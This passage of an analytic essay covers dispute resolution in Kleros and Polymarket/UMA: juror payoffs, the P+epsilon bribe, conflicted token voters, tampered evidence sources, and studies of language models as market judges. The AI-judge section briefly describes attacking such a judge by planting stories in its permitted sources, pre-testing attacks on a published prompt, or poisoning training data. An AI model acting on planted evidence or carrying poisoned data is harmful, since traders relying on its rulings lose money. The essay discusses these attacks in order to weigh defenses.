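Suppose the client lost the first round. To appeal, the client deposits $280, and the developer then has to deposit $210. The jurors receive $140 of the $490 total, and the side that finally wins receives the remaining $350, for a profit of $140 if it is the developer or $70 if it is the client. If the client pays and the developer doesn't, the client wins by default, even though the only jury to hear the case ruled for the developer.

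Outsiders can pay a side's deposit in return for that profit. This crowdfunding is meant to protect a party who is right but short of cash. With these numbers, an outsider breaks even by funding the developer if the developer has a 60% chance of winning, or by funding the client if the client has an 80% chance. Outsiders who put the client's chance between 40% and 80% would expect to lose money by funding either side. A developer with a 55% chance and no spare $210 could therefore lose the whole $10,000 by default. Lesaege and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which exists because the jurors' fees come out of the pot. They suggest combining crowdfunding with insurance that both parties pay into before the first ruling.

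The deposit also discourages appeals over small claims. A client who lost a $100 case would risk $280 to gain $170 (the claim plus the developer's stake), which makes sense only if the chance of winning is above 62%. For the $10,000 job, a chance of about 3% is enough.

### The p plus epsilon bribe

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe that can cost the briber nothing, an idea Buterin credits to Andrew Miller. Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, had himself proposed an early version of this kind of voting. In his simplified game, a juror earns P for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise.

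If P is $20 and the developer did deliver, an attacker could promise $21 to every juror who votes "not delivered", payable only if the majority votes "delivered". The extra dollar is the epsilon (ε), the usual mathematical symbol for a small amount. The attacker can lock the money in a smart contract, so jurors don't have to trust the promise.

| | Juror votes correctly | Juror votes wrongly |
|---|---|---|
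| Most others vote correctly | P = $20 | P + ε = $21, from the attacker |
| Most others vote wrongly | $0 | P = $20, the normal reward |

Voting wrongly pays more in both rows, so a juror who cares only about money will do it even if convinced that the attack will fail. If every juror reasons this way, the wrong answer wins and the attacker pays nothing, because the condition for the bribe is never met.

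The table leaves out the case where the other jurors are evenly split, which DanielVarga pointed out in a LessWrong comment on *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*. The juror's own vote then decides the majority, so voting wrongly earns $20, the same as voting correctly. This will be rare on a jury of 99, but on a jury of three it happens whenever the other two disagree.

Kleros makes the bribe more expensive. A juror who votes wrongly and loses also forfeits the $30 deposit, so the attacker has to offer at least $51. The possibility of an appeal adds much more. Suppose two of three jurors take the bribe, the third refuses, and an appeal reverses the ruling. The third juror then collects all the fees and both forfeited deposits, or $120. To make taking the bribe more attractive even then, the attacker must promise each juror more than $150. In general, with M jurors,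 a fee of f and a deposit of D, the bribe has to exceed

Mf + (M − 1)D + D = M(f + D).

That comes to $350 each for seven jurors and $750 each for fifteen. Promising $750 to all fifteen would tie up $11,250, more than the booking page is worth. But the attacker still gets the money back if the attack succeeds, and jurors who doubt that anyone will appeal may accept much less. The client or developer in a $100 case will often have no reason to appeal, so this defense is weakest for small claims.

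Jurors could also try to exploit the attacker by having 51% vote correctly and 49% wrongly, so that the right answer wins and the minority collects the bribes. Buterin found that this plan fails if the bribe is large enough, because each juror then earns more by always voting wrongly.

A defender of the right answer could offer a counter-bribe. Paying $2 to everyone who votes correctly would raise the top-left payoff to $22, above the attacker's $21. But the defender has to pay if this works, while the attacker can raise the original promise at no cost as long as the attack succeeds. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, nevertheless argues that even the simple game may be somewhat resistant to bribery.

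The last defense is a fork. If an attacker controls more than half of all PNK, the other holders can move to a copy of Kleros in which the disputed ruling went the other way, expecting the attacker's tokens on the original version to lose most of their value. In the 2021 proposal, each holder states how much support a breakaway version needs before they will join it. But the escrowed money still follows the majority's ruling, so the fork punishes the attacker without repaying the victim. Holders also seem unlikely to split a currency over a dispute as small as one booking page.

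Kleros reports that its pilot showed "a fair amount of resistance" to these bribes, but the prizes were small compared with a large escrow. The pilot also led to a dispute in which Kleros was a party. LexDAO's *The Case of the 50 ETH Doge* recounts that Kleros offered 50 ETH, Ethereum's currency, to anyone who could trick the system into accepting a picture of a cat. When someone did, Kleros called the entry invalid. The dispute went to Kleros's own court, which ruled for Kleros. The ruling may well have been correct, but the jurors held tokens whose value depended on Kleros.

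### A Kleros vote in a Mexican court

An escrow contract pays out automatically, but a landlord in Mexico needed a court to enforce a Kleros decision. The arbitration clause that Asialaw quotes required a human arbitrator to send the case to Kleros for a decision "on a strict legal basis" and then write that decision into a signed award. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration Tech Toolbox* (2022), the arbitrator referred the case on 3 November 2020, three jurors had decided it by 23 November, the arbitrator issued the award in Guadalajara four days later, and a Mexican court enforced it on 28 May 2021.

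As the same article points out, the court enforced a traditional award that incorporated the vote by reference, so the case doesn't establish that a court would enforce a Kleros vote directly. The Kleros team believes its process can fit within legally binding arbitration. Hochgürtel disagrees, because arbitrators have to look for the best-justified answer, whereas Kleros rewards jurors for predicting one another's votes. Her objection arguably also applies to an arbitrator who copies the jurors' decision, since nobody is then required to weigh the arguments.

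### Language models as jurors

The Kleros team has since tested language models on real cases. Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some customer complaints to Kleros, including disputed card charges and failed transfers. In *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* (Wolters Kluwer), Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean describe giving language models 99 of these cases and the same decision rules the human jurors had. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the human result.

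The next version, Claude Opus 4.8, reached the same decision as Opus 4.7 in 88 cases. Ten of the 11 changes favored the company, whose share of wins rose from 86% to 95%. One change concerned a charge of roughly $60 on a card dormant since 2022. Lemon had produced no evidence that the customer authorized the payment. Opus 4.7 treated this as strong evidence of fraud, while Opus 4.8 ruled that the customer still had to prove the claim. Either view is defensible, so a contract should specify who bears the burden of proof, or a software update could change the answer.

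Ast and colleagues recommend panels of several models to average out their leanings, which works only if the leanings differ. Based on the published totals, a majority vote among these three models would have favored the customer in four to seven cases, at most half as many as Opus 4.7 alone. Fewer rulings for the customer are not necessarily worse, since the human jurors may have been too generous to customers.

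Human jurors could also consult a model before voting, and the payment rule gives them a reason to. A juror who expects the other two to ask ChatGPT can best predict the majority by asking it too. If jurors on appeal do the same, a jury of fifteen adds $300 in fees but little independent judgment.

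## Polymarket and UMA: token holders decide which bets are paid

UMA, the oracle that rules on contested bets at Polymarket, lets everyone who has staked its token vote on every dispute, with one vote per token, whereas Kleros draws a few jurors for each dispute. Polymarket disputes also involve much larger sums than a typical marketplace dispute, and the voters can bet on the question they are deciding.

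Traders on Polymarket buy shares in the possible answers to a question. A "Yes" share pays $1 if the answer is yes and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents suggests that traders put the chance at about 30%. Trading continues during a dispute, when the price mostly reflects how traders expect the vote to go.

### From a proposal to a payout

Each market has written rules that name a source of evidence and an end date. According to Polymarket's *Resolution*, once an answer seems to be known, a proposer submits it with a bond, typically $750, and a two-hour challenge window opens. If nobody objects, the proposer gets the bond back with a reward, and holders of the winning shares can collect their money.

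A challenger has to post a bond of the same size. The first challenge only starts a new round with a new proposal. If someone challenges the new proposal too, the question goes to UMA's token holders. The two sides then argue on the chat service Discord for a day or two before a vote that lasts about 48 hours. A market that goes through both challenges and the vote takes four to six days to settle.

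Whoever is right recovers the bond and receives half of the other side's. A challenger with no bet in the market therefore risks $750 to gain $375, which makes sense only with at least a two-thirds chance of being right. If a successful second challenge would also win the challenger $10,000 in bets, a 7% chance is enough. So most of the people with a good reason to challenge a proposal are traders who would lose money from it.

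According to UMA, stakers submit secret votes for 24 hours and reveal them over the next 24. An answer needs at least 65% of all staked tokens to win. UMA's *DVM 2.0*, which describes the voting system introduced in 2023, also specifies a minimum turnout of five million tokens. A vote that falls short of either threshold moves to the next round, and after four such delays it can drop out of the system.

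Stakers who vote against the winning answer, or don't vote, lose 0.1% of their stake, and those who voted for it share the proceeds. For someone with $1,000 staked, the penalty is $1. If a tenth of the stake is on the losing side or absent, voting with the majority avoids that penalty and earns 11 cents. These amounts are too small to motivate anyone to spend an hour researching a subject like Ukrainian geology before voting.

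UMA's documentation says that 99.8% of requests settle without a vote. In a 2025 blog post, UMA said that about 2% of proposals were disputed, and that more than 80% of those disputes were over proposals made too early. Only about 0.4% of proposals were therefore disputed as inaccurate. The post concludes that voters "converge on the same answer" in 99.6% of the requests that reach a vote. This doesn't follow, because 99.6% is the share of all proposals that weren't disputed as inaccurate, and most of those never reached the voters.

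The low dispute rate also understates how much money disputes can tie up, because some disputed markets are much larger than average. Polymarket handled $26.2 billion of trades in the first quarter of 2026, according to ReadOn's *Strange Judges*. If disputed markets were of average size, the 0.2% that are disputed would account for about $52 million of that. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a single market on peace with Iran that stalled in June with $345 million at stake. The contract required a "permanent" peace, and the two sides had reached an interim agreement.

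### The minerals deal

In March 2025 traders had about $7 million in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. UMA's voters settled the market as "Yes" in late March, though the two governments didn't sign a deal until 30 April. One holder cast about five million tokens, roughly a quarter of the votes, through several accounts.

A holder with 25% of the tokens cannot win a vote alone. Assuming that nearly all stakers voted, however, that holder could reach the 65% threshold with the support of just over half of the remaining tokens, while opponents would need 87% of them.

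Polymarket told its users that the outcome went against their expectations and its own clarification of the rules, but it refused refunds, saying this was not a market failure. Some critics called the vote an attack by the large holder. Others thought the big voters had no bets and ignored the clarification to avoid being penalized for voting with the minority. Either way, the voters were at fault, because no deal had been finished. The second explanation is in some ways more worrying because it doesn't require anyone to have acted in bad faith, and Kleros's jurors have the same reason to follow a mistaken majority.

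### Zelensky's suit and other arguments about words

In a larger market, traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He had worn military-style clothes since the Russian invasion. At the NATO summit in The Hague he appeared in a black jacket with matching trousers, and several news outlets called the outfit a suit. Accounts date the appearance to 24 or 25 June, both before the deadline.

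Traders exchanged more than $200 million of shares in this market. Its rules relied on a consensus of credible reporting and did not define a suit. Polymarket said that no such consensus existed, and the voters settled on "No" in July. On 4 July, a post on UMA's forum had called for penalties against voters who had allegedly coordinated to answer "too early" after the deadline had passed.

The first problem in this case was the vague rules. A tailor could have argued for either answer, and someone counting newspaper captions might have disagreed with the tailor. The vagueness also changed what people were betting on. In *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds*, a trader called RememberAmalek admitted to betting on how UMA would rule rather than on the facts.

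Polymarket can publish "additional context" after trading has begun. Its documentation says that voters should consider these clarifications and that they can't change the fundamental intent of the question, but in practice a clarification can decide the vote. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026), a Barron's article, describes a $12 million market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump told reporters that he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. On 29 March a voter with roughly 10% of the votes announced a "Yes" on Discord, and the odds of "Yes" rose to 96.5% without any fresh news. Polymarket then issued a clarification saying that credible reporting had not reached a consensus. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the market paid "No".

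UMA hides votes so that nobody can copy them, but it can't stop voters from announcing them, as this voter did. A voter who owned "Yes" shares could announce a "Yes" vote, sell the shares after the price rose and then vote "No". Devor doesn't report that this voter did so.

In June 2026, UMA's voters settled a Polymarket bet by ruling that Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, had not sold any by 31 May. "No" received 98.6% of the voting power, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). Two holders of "Yes" shares sued Polymarket and its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, in New York on 3 July. They argue that the market's designated source, a company filing with the US securities regulator, disclosed a sale, according to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision*. The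 98.6% vote doesn't prove them wrong, because voters who expect a landslide have a reason to join it.

### The map and the thermometer

The obvious way to fix a vague rule is to name one precise source. Several markets on the war in Ukraine relied on the online front-line map of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research organization. One took bets on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by 15 November 2025, and under its rules the outcome depended on whether the map showed Russian control of a particular road junction.

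On the night of the deadline, someone edited the map to show a Russian advance there. The market paid "Yes", and the advance was gone from the map by the next morning. The institute said that the edit was unauthorized and that it had removed the change before the next day's mapping began. The timing makes it natural to suspect a link to the bets, but the institute did not say who made the edit or why.

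The rule in this case was clear, but the evidence was false. Anyone who followed the rule exactly while the edit was up would have answered "Yes", and a language model that read only the map would have paid the same people. The short challenge window made the problem worse, because a false entry has to stay up only until someone has proposed an answer and two hours have passed, and few organizations check their website for errors overnight. Waiting a day for corrections would probably have caught this edit, but it would also have delayed every honest payout by a day.

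In April 2026, Polymarket's traders could bet on the day's highest temperature in Paris, which the markets took from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. Twice that month, the station recorded a sudden evening jump in temperature that made unlikely bets pay. Météo-France, the national weather service, suspected tampering with the instrument and complained to the police. Polymarket later moved its Paris markets to a station at Le Bourget airport.

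If the suspicion is right, the evidence was again unreliable, though this time the source's owner published its readings in good faith. Heating a thermometer costs almost nothing, so under the earlier condition for profitable manipulation, only the risk of prosecution deters it. Using a different airport's readings doesn't change that. Comparing several stations and ignoring one that disagrees sharply with its neighbors would be safer, because a cheat would then have to tamper with most of them on the same evening.

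Traders can also manipulate a source without breaking into anything. Some of Polymarket's bitcoin markets last five minutes and settle automatically on a price feed from Chainlink, another oracle. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) summarizes a working paper on about 16,000 of these contracts. Researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University found recurring bursts of buying or selling on the exchange Binance in the last seconds before settlement. If a trader's bet is large enough, pushing the bitcoin price past the level that wins it can be profitable even if the trader loses a little on the bitcoin itself.

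The researchers estimate that this shifted about $1.28 million from ordinary traders to more sophisticated ones in two months. The average was only $80 per contract, which may be why it went on for so long. They blame the design of the contracts rather than prediction markets in general. One remedy would be to settle on the average price over the five minutes, since holding a price up for minutes costs more than moving it for a second.

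### Voters with bets of their own

In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation of UMA's voters, *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026). According to *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026), the investigation found that at least 60% of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts. It also found that the ten largest wallets controlled more than half of the votes in most disputes, and that at least one voter had money on the outcome in about one in five. ReadOn puts the number of disputes with such a voter at more than 300 over the past year.

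A separate Bloomberg analysis from the same month, covered in Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*, found that nine wallets held nearly half the voting power. This figure often appears alongside the ones above. Both analyses show that voting power is concentrated, and the real concentration may be higher because one holder can use several wallets, as in the minerals vote.

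Devor found conflicts far more often than the Journal did. In a random sample of 50 markets that went to a vote, 36 (72%) had at least one voter with an active bet, compared with the Journal's 20%. Chance can't plausibly explain so large a gap, even with a sample this small. The Journal may have counted disputes that never reached a vote, or used a stricter test for linking a wallet to a bettor. Measuring the true share requires linking anonymous accounts, and a careful voter can hide a link by betting from a fresh wallet.

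In all 36 markets, the voters with bets voted the way they had bet. They could have been protecting their bets, but honest voters would do the same, since someone who thinks the answer is "Yes" will both buy "Yes" and vote for it. A better test would look at cases where the evidence changed after the bet and check whether the vote changed with it.

UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the conflicted votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". Polymarket replied that voters who get it wrong lose tokens, which gives them a strong reason not to vote against a verifiable outcome, whatever they have bet. The penalty seems too small for that. In May 2026 the token traded at about 51 cents, so even a holder of five million tokens, worth $2.55 million, would lose only $2,550 for a wrong vote, far less than the amount at stake in a $10,000 bet. The system also has no independent check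 on which votes are wrong, so if the conflicted side wins, the honest voters are the ones who lose tokens.

Lambur's point is stronger, since a vote that doesn't change the outcome harms nobody directly. But it covers only conflicted voters' own votes. They can also argue on Discord, where other voters get their information.

A voter who goes by "Scout" acknowledged that he regularly voted on markets in which he had bets, and he defended the practice. He had sat on the committee of UMA.rocks, a startup that pools people's tokens and casts around 8% of the votes. UMA.rocks removed him after allegations of manipulation, which he denied. He told the Journal that the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest", and said that people without a bet spend five minutes at most on a question.

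He is probably right about the five minutes, since the penalty on a $1,000 stake is a dollar. But a trader who has bet on "Yes" is motivated to find arguments for "Yes". Larger penalties and rewards would give neutral voters a reason to do the work, but would also make it more expensive to disagree with a mistaken majority.

### The price of a majority

UMA's more fundamental defense is that a corrupt ruling would destroy the token's value, so anyone who bought enough tokens to force the ruling would lose their investment. About 20 million tokens took part in the minerals vote. If those are all the staked tokens, holders of 13 million can decide any market, and at 51 cents each those tokens are worth about $6.6 million. An outsider who bought tokens from people who don't vote would need about 37 million, because staking them would also raise the total. They would cost about $19 million, not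 counting the price increase the purchase would cause.

Either sum is small compared with the $200 million or $345 million traded in a market, though this comparison somewhat exaggerates the danger. Trading volume counts the same share each time it changes hands, and an attacker can win only what others have bet on the opposite side. But UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* acknowledges that it is "probably not entirely true" that the token would be worthless after an attack, since attackers could probably sell their tokens for something. Stakers must therefore wait seven days to withdraw, which gives the price time to fall. If it fell by half, an attacker who had paid $6.6 million would lose $3.3 million and would need to win more than that in bets to profit.

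In May 2026, the price of UMA's token was 98% below its 2021 peak, while Polymarket's business had grown enormously. The value of the staked tokens that protect votes from manipulation has been falling as the amount a manipulator could win has grown, and nothing in the design links the two. A rule could link them by capping the bets in a market at some fraction of the stake's value, but it would also limit Polymarket's revenue.

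### Limits on who may propose

In August 2025, before the Journal's investigation, UMA's token holders approved the most visible reform, a contract that lets Polymarket restrict proposals in a given market to a list of approved addresses. The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reports that the first list had 37 addresses, including employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the organization behind UMA. Critics objected that the change centralized the process and that clearer market rules would help more.

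According to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025), wrong proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month, compared with August. The list of approved proposers had grown to 177 addresses by November. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* now requires at least five proposals in the past six months and an accuracy above 95%. Anyone can still challenge a proposal.

Restricting proposers to a list is a sensible way to reduce premature proposals, which caused most of the disputes. It doesn't address unclear wording such as "suit", false evidence such as the map, or voters who have bet on the outcome. UMA held 354 votes on Polymarket's questions in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier. By mid-May, disputes for the year had passed 1,150, more than in all of 2025. Polymarket was handling many more markets by then, so the list may have prevented some disputes even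 though the total rose.

Coplan has called the process "messy" and promised improvements. Polymarket's newer US platform doesn't use UMA. Its rival Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, has always kept the final say on its own markets. Polymarket had a legal reason to hand disputes on its international platform to outsiders. It settled with the US derivatives regulator in 2022, and using outsiders supported its argument that the platform was decentralized and beyond American jurisdiction. Polymarket disclaims responsibility for disputes over resolution in its terms of use, but it writes the rules, issues the clarifications and once refunded traders because it believed UMA had got the answer wrong.

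*Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets* (Smith, 2026) reports that the second version of Polymarket's contracts, which the company was testing in October 2026, can take results from UMA, Chainlink or other sources. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a security review of the link between this version and UMA, describes how much it depends on trusted people. Even an undisputed answer becomes final only when an authorized "resolver" settles it, and the code sets no deadline for doing so. The auditors also found that a change to one of UMA's settings could have left markets that only a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator could resolve. UMA fixed that fault, but the administrator's power to settle a market was part of the design.

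## Committing a language model to settle a prediction market: the proposal and the tests

UMA's voters can bet on the questions they decide, and Polymarket can clarify a market's rules while people are still trading in it. In January 2026, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposed in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* that a language model decide instead. Nobody would be able to replace the model or change its instructions once trading had begun.

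### Hall's proposal

The creator of a market would write its rules as usual, but would also name a dated version of a model, the exact prompt it will receive and the sources it may consult. A record of these choices would go on the blockchain before trading opens, so traders could read it and stay away if they didn't like it. At settlement, software would run that model with that prompt, and the answer would determine who gets the money.

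Hall's best argument is that the model has nothing to gain. It owns no UMA tokens or "Yes" shares, and nobody can offer it a bribe. Traders would also know the rules in advance. In the market on whether Trump would talk to Xi, a late clarification changed the result of the vote. Hall's scheme would have required the market's creator to state in the prompt, before trading began, whether Trump's own claim to have talked to Xi would count as sufficient evidence.

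He also argues that traders can allow for a model's mistakes: "The model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable." Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and the judge gets 10% of cases wrong in either direction. A "Yes" share then pays out with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so a fair price is 82 cents. Traders who buy at that price break even on average. But the price understates the chance of the event by eight points, and Hall himself complains that bad resolution makes prices a mixture of the real odds and guesses about the judge.

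Choosing a model in advance to settle a market doesn't determine which evidence it should use. More than $6 million was bet on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, in which the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner and the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. If a model had judged that market, its creator would still have had to decide in advance between official results and credible reporting. In another of Hall's examples, a market on the end of a US government shutdown relied on the federal personnel office's website. Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the site didn't change until the 13th, so people who had bet on the 12th lost, as they would have with a model told to follow that website.

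Hall concedes that models can misread articles or invent facts. Someone could also plant a story in a permitted source, which he thinks would be expensive with a major outlet but feasible with a small one, and anyone can test an attack on the published model and prompt beforehand. An attacker could also try to corrupt a model's training data, but would have to do so long before the market opened. If every creator picks a different model and prompt, traders will find it harder to compare markets. Hall therefore wants platforms to start with small stakes and converge on tested defaults. He would let people decide how to handle obviously wrong answers, but doesn't say whether they could stop a payment in a market that is already running, which would bring back the discretion he wants to remove.

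Hall works with the research lab of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and advises technology companies and blockchain protocols. The firm's crypto arm has invested in Gensyn, which launched a platform for AI-settled markets three months after his article, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026). Hall's article carries a disclaimer that its views are not the firm's, but the firm stands to profit if the idea catches on.

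### If the model is withdrawn

AI companies retire old versions of the models they host, so a market on an event two years away could still be open when the model chosen to settle it is retired. Hall doesn't say what should happen then.

Existing markets have a similar problem with websites that might close. Accrue lists a group of markets on which company would have the best AI model at the end of January 2026, according to a public leaderboard. If the leaderboard disappeared for good, the rules called for "another resolution source" without naming one, so somebody would have had to choose one after the bets were placed. In another market listed on Accrue that uses the same leaderboard, "No" wins if the leaderboard disappears for good. That rule is clear, but it distorts the price. If the leaderboard has a 5% chance of disappearing, a "Yes" share in an otherwise certain outcome is worth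 only 95 cents.

Switching to the company's next model can also change decisions. In the Kleros team's test on customer complaints, Claude Opus 4.8 decided 11 of 99 cases differently from Opus 4.7. A contract could name a backup model and the conditions for using it, or refund everyone.

A model with open weights largely avoids the problem, because anyone can keep a copy of the numbers that determine its behavior. Getting the same verdict from the copy takes some care. Bankless describes a system called EigenAI that requires everyone to use the same type of graphics chip and replaces the standard math software with versions that always add numbers in the same order. Even then, a rerun is reliable only if someone saved the full input, including any web pages the judge found.

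### Results by subject

The value of this proposal depends on how often models get the answer right. In *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, Vass, Ward and Zintus-art (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o for Chainlink on 1,660 finished Polymarket markets, each with more than $100,000 of trading. Their system rewrote each question with explicit dates, collected web pages and had the model extract an answer. It matched Polymarket's result in 89.3% of markets overall, with 99.7% for sports, 85.0% for cryptocurrency and 84.3% for politics.

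Many sites report the final score of a football match. The system did poorly on questions such as whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March, because journalists rarely publish such counts. It also confused the date of an event with the date of the page describing it, though stating the dates explicitly in the question helped. The 89.3% may overstate how well the system performs, since heavily traded markets get a lot of news coverage and the test didn't exclude events that could have been in GPT-4o's training data.

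UMA has been testing its own bot on live markets since March 2025. The bot sends questions about sports and prices to a program that queries a data service directly, and open-ended questions to a search model. UMA (2025) reported in June that the bot had processed more than 3,000 markets and was right about 78% of the time, or 95% excluding markets that resolved as "too early" or as an even split. Its accuracy was 99.3% on sports and asset prices. On questions about how often a politician would say a particular word, its accuracy was 72% (again excluding "too early" markets), because it had to find the right video and a transcript good enough to count from.

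The bot published its answers on X and moved no money. In July, UMA (2025) explained that the bot started work only after a person had proposed an answer, which suggested that evidence existed. A checking step also rejected the bot's answer if Polymarket's price implied at least an 85% chance of the opposite answer. Both features make sense for an assistant, but they mean that the bot's score partly reflects what people already knew. If the bot settled markets by itself, a trader could delay a correct answer by pushing the price of the opposite answer to 85%.

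The software also deletes any sentence without a link, but a link can be made up. Columbia Journalism Review found AI-written news timelines on Polymarket that cited nonexistent Associated Press articles. Those timelines didn't settle any bets, but a judge that invents sources the same way would pass a filter that only checks for a link.

UMA compares its bot with human proposers, whose answers went undisputed 98.2% of the time. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) mistakenly reports this figure as the accuracy of human answers. The figure includes wrong answers that nobody disputed and leaves out right answers that someone did.

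### Agreement with UMA on disputed markets

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, published in April 2026, tests language models on disputed markets, the ones that most need a judge. Junhao Wen and two colleagues searched records of 140,582 Polymarket events and found 259 markets that had been disputed and then settled. They ran five models three times on each market and took the majority answer. The models could search the web, but the prompt instructed them to use only information from before UMA's decision.

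| Model | Agreement with the final result | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

DeepSeek, which had the best score, disagreed with the official result in 27 of the 259 markets, but we can't tell from the score which was right. Suppose that 20 official results were wrong. If all 20 were among DeepSeek's disagreements, the model was right in 252 markets, or 97%. If it made the same 20 mistakes as the voters, it was right in only 212, or 82%. Its agreement would be 89.58% either way. Tuning a model to raise this score would train it to copy the voters' errors, including any that came from their bets.

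The models may also have been predicting the vote instead of judging the evidence, because they could look up Polymarket's price, which reflects traders' forecast of the vote, without breaking the time limit. The time limit was only an instruction, so searches could also have returned later articles.

Another problem with the sample is that some of its 259 markets probably never reached a vote. Wen and colleagues included every settled market with at least one dispute, but a market goes to UMA's voters only after a second dispute, and the history they give as typical (proposed, disputed, proposed, resolved) has just one. Many of the markets may also have been easy, since a dispute over a premature proposal can have an obvious answer a few days later.

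The same team also tested whether models could predict disputes from the rules alone. After seeing 12 examples, four models read the text of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed markets. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 57% of the time but caught only about a third of the disputed markets, and GPT-4o was right 40% of the time. The team concluded that disputes come mainly from events and conflicting reports, and that the wording of the rules matters little.

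*Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, later work from Hall's newsletter Free Systems, suggests that this conclusion was too strong. GPT-4.1 graded contracts from a sample of 10,000 on Kalshi and Polymarket for ten kinds of flaw. A conventional statistical model then learned from actual disputes which grades predicted a dispute. Given one disputed contract and one undisputed one, it picked the disputed contract about three times out of four. The flaws that best predicted a dispute were a vague central question, uncertainty about which person or thing counted, and no named source.

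The difference may be due to the second group's training on real outcomes. That group also left out disputes over premature proposals, which careful wording would do little to prevent. GPT-4.1 may have recognized some famous disputes, which would inflate the result, and the group plans to test its method on markets that haven't settled yet. If the method works there, a platform could use the grades to fix a question before anyone bets on it.

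### Three models and their shared errors

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested whether using several models as judges works better than using one. It gave GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B 1,189 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi. For each question, all three models received the same packet of up to ten web sources, so differences between their answers came from how they read the evidence. Kalshi's staff had decided the correct answers, usually from a source named in advance, which makes those answers a better benchmark than the result of a contested vote.

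DeepSeek was the best single model, at 82.42%. A simple majority vote scored 82.93%, and a vote weighted by each model's stated confidence scored 83.43%. The weighted vote got only about 12 more questions right than DeepSeek alone, a difference that could be due to luck. A judge that always answered "No" would have scored 59%.

If the models had made their mistakes independently, a majority of three would have been right about 91% of the time. But the correlation between their errors ranged from 0.529 to 0.689, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was wrong too in 77% of cases. All three were wrong together on 114 questions, compared with about seven expected if their errors were independent. Vass and colleagues had worried about this a year earlier, since models increasingly train on the same data.

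Some of the shared errors came from the packet. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, and all three models answered "No". For another question, the sources had only old forecasts for the S&P 500 index, and the models took the lack of a reported figure to mean that the index had never passed the threshold. A third question concerned cuts to Medicaid, the US health program. The models concluded that the cuts would probably be large enough but still answered "No", because no source confirmed that the bill had become law.

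In all three cases, the models treated missing evidence as evidence that nothing had happened. Kota gave them no third option and suggests letting them abstain. A trader who noticed this tendency could buy "No" in markets with little news coverage. For the $10,000 booking page, the same tendency would hurt a developer who had done the work but documented it badly.

### Why the debate scored lower

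Kota also had the models debate. Each answered alone, read the other two models' anonymous reasoning and answered again. Accuracy fell to about 76%, lower than any of the models scored alone. Kota's explanation is that a confident but mistaken model can persuade a correct one to change its answer. In arithmetic, the other models can check each step of an argument and find the mistake, but when the evidence about an event is ambiguous, a well-written wrong argument can look as good as a right one.

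Models changing their answers after reading each other's reasoning can't account for the drop of almost seven percentage points. Across all three models, 45 answers changed from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two. GPT-5 Nano did lose more than it gained, dropping 26 correct answers and correcting only 16 wrong ones.

Nearly all of the drop came from questions on which the models agreed in the first round, when they worked alone. In the debate experiment, they were unanimous in that round on 1,002 questions and wrong on 198 of them. In the experiment without debate, they were unanimous on 978 and wrong on 114. The two methods made almost the same number of errors on the remaining questions, so something had already gone wrong before the models saw each other's arguments.

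One possible cause is the prompt, which was worded differently in the two experiments. The debate prompt included an instruction to decide based only on the evidence provided, which could have made the models more likely to answer "No" when the packet contained little evidence, though Kota didn't test this. A fair test would start the debate from the answers the models had already given in the other experiment. Until someone runs that test, the results give no reason to pay for a debate, but they also don't show that debating does much harm. They suggest that a few words in a prompt can matter more than the number of judges, and under Hall's proposal those words would be fixed before trading.

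### Newer models

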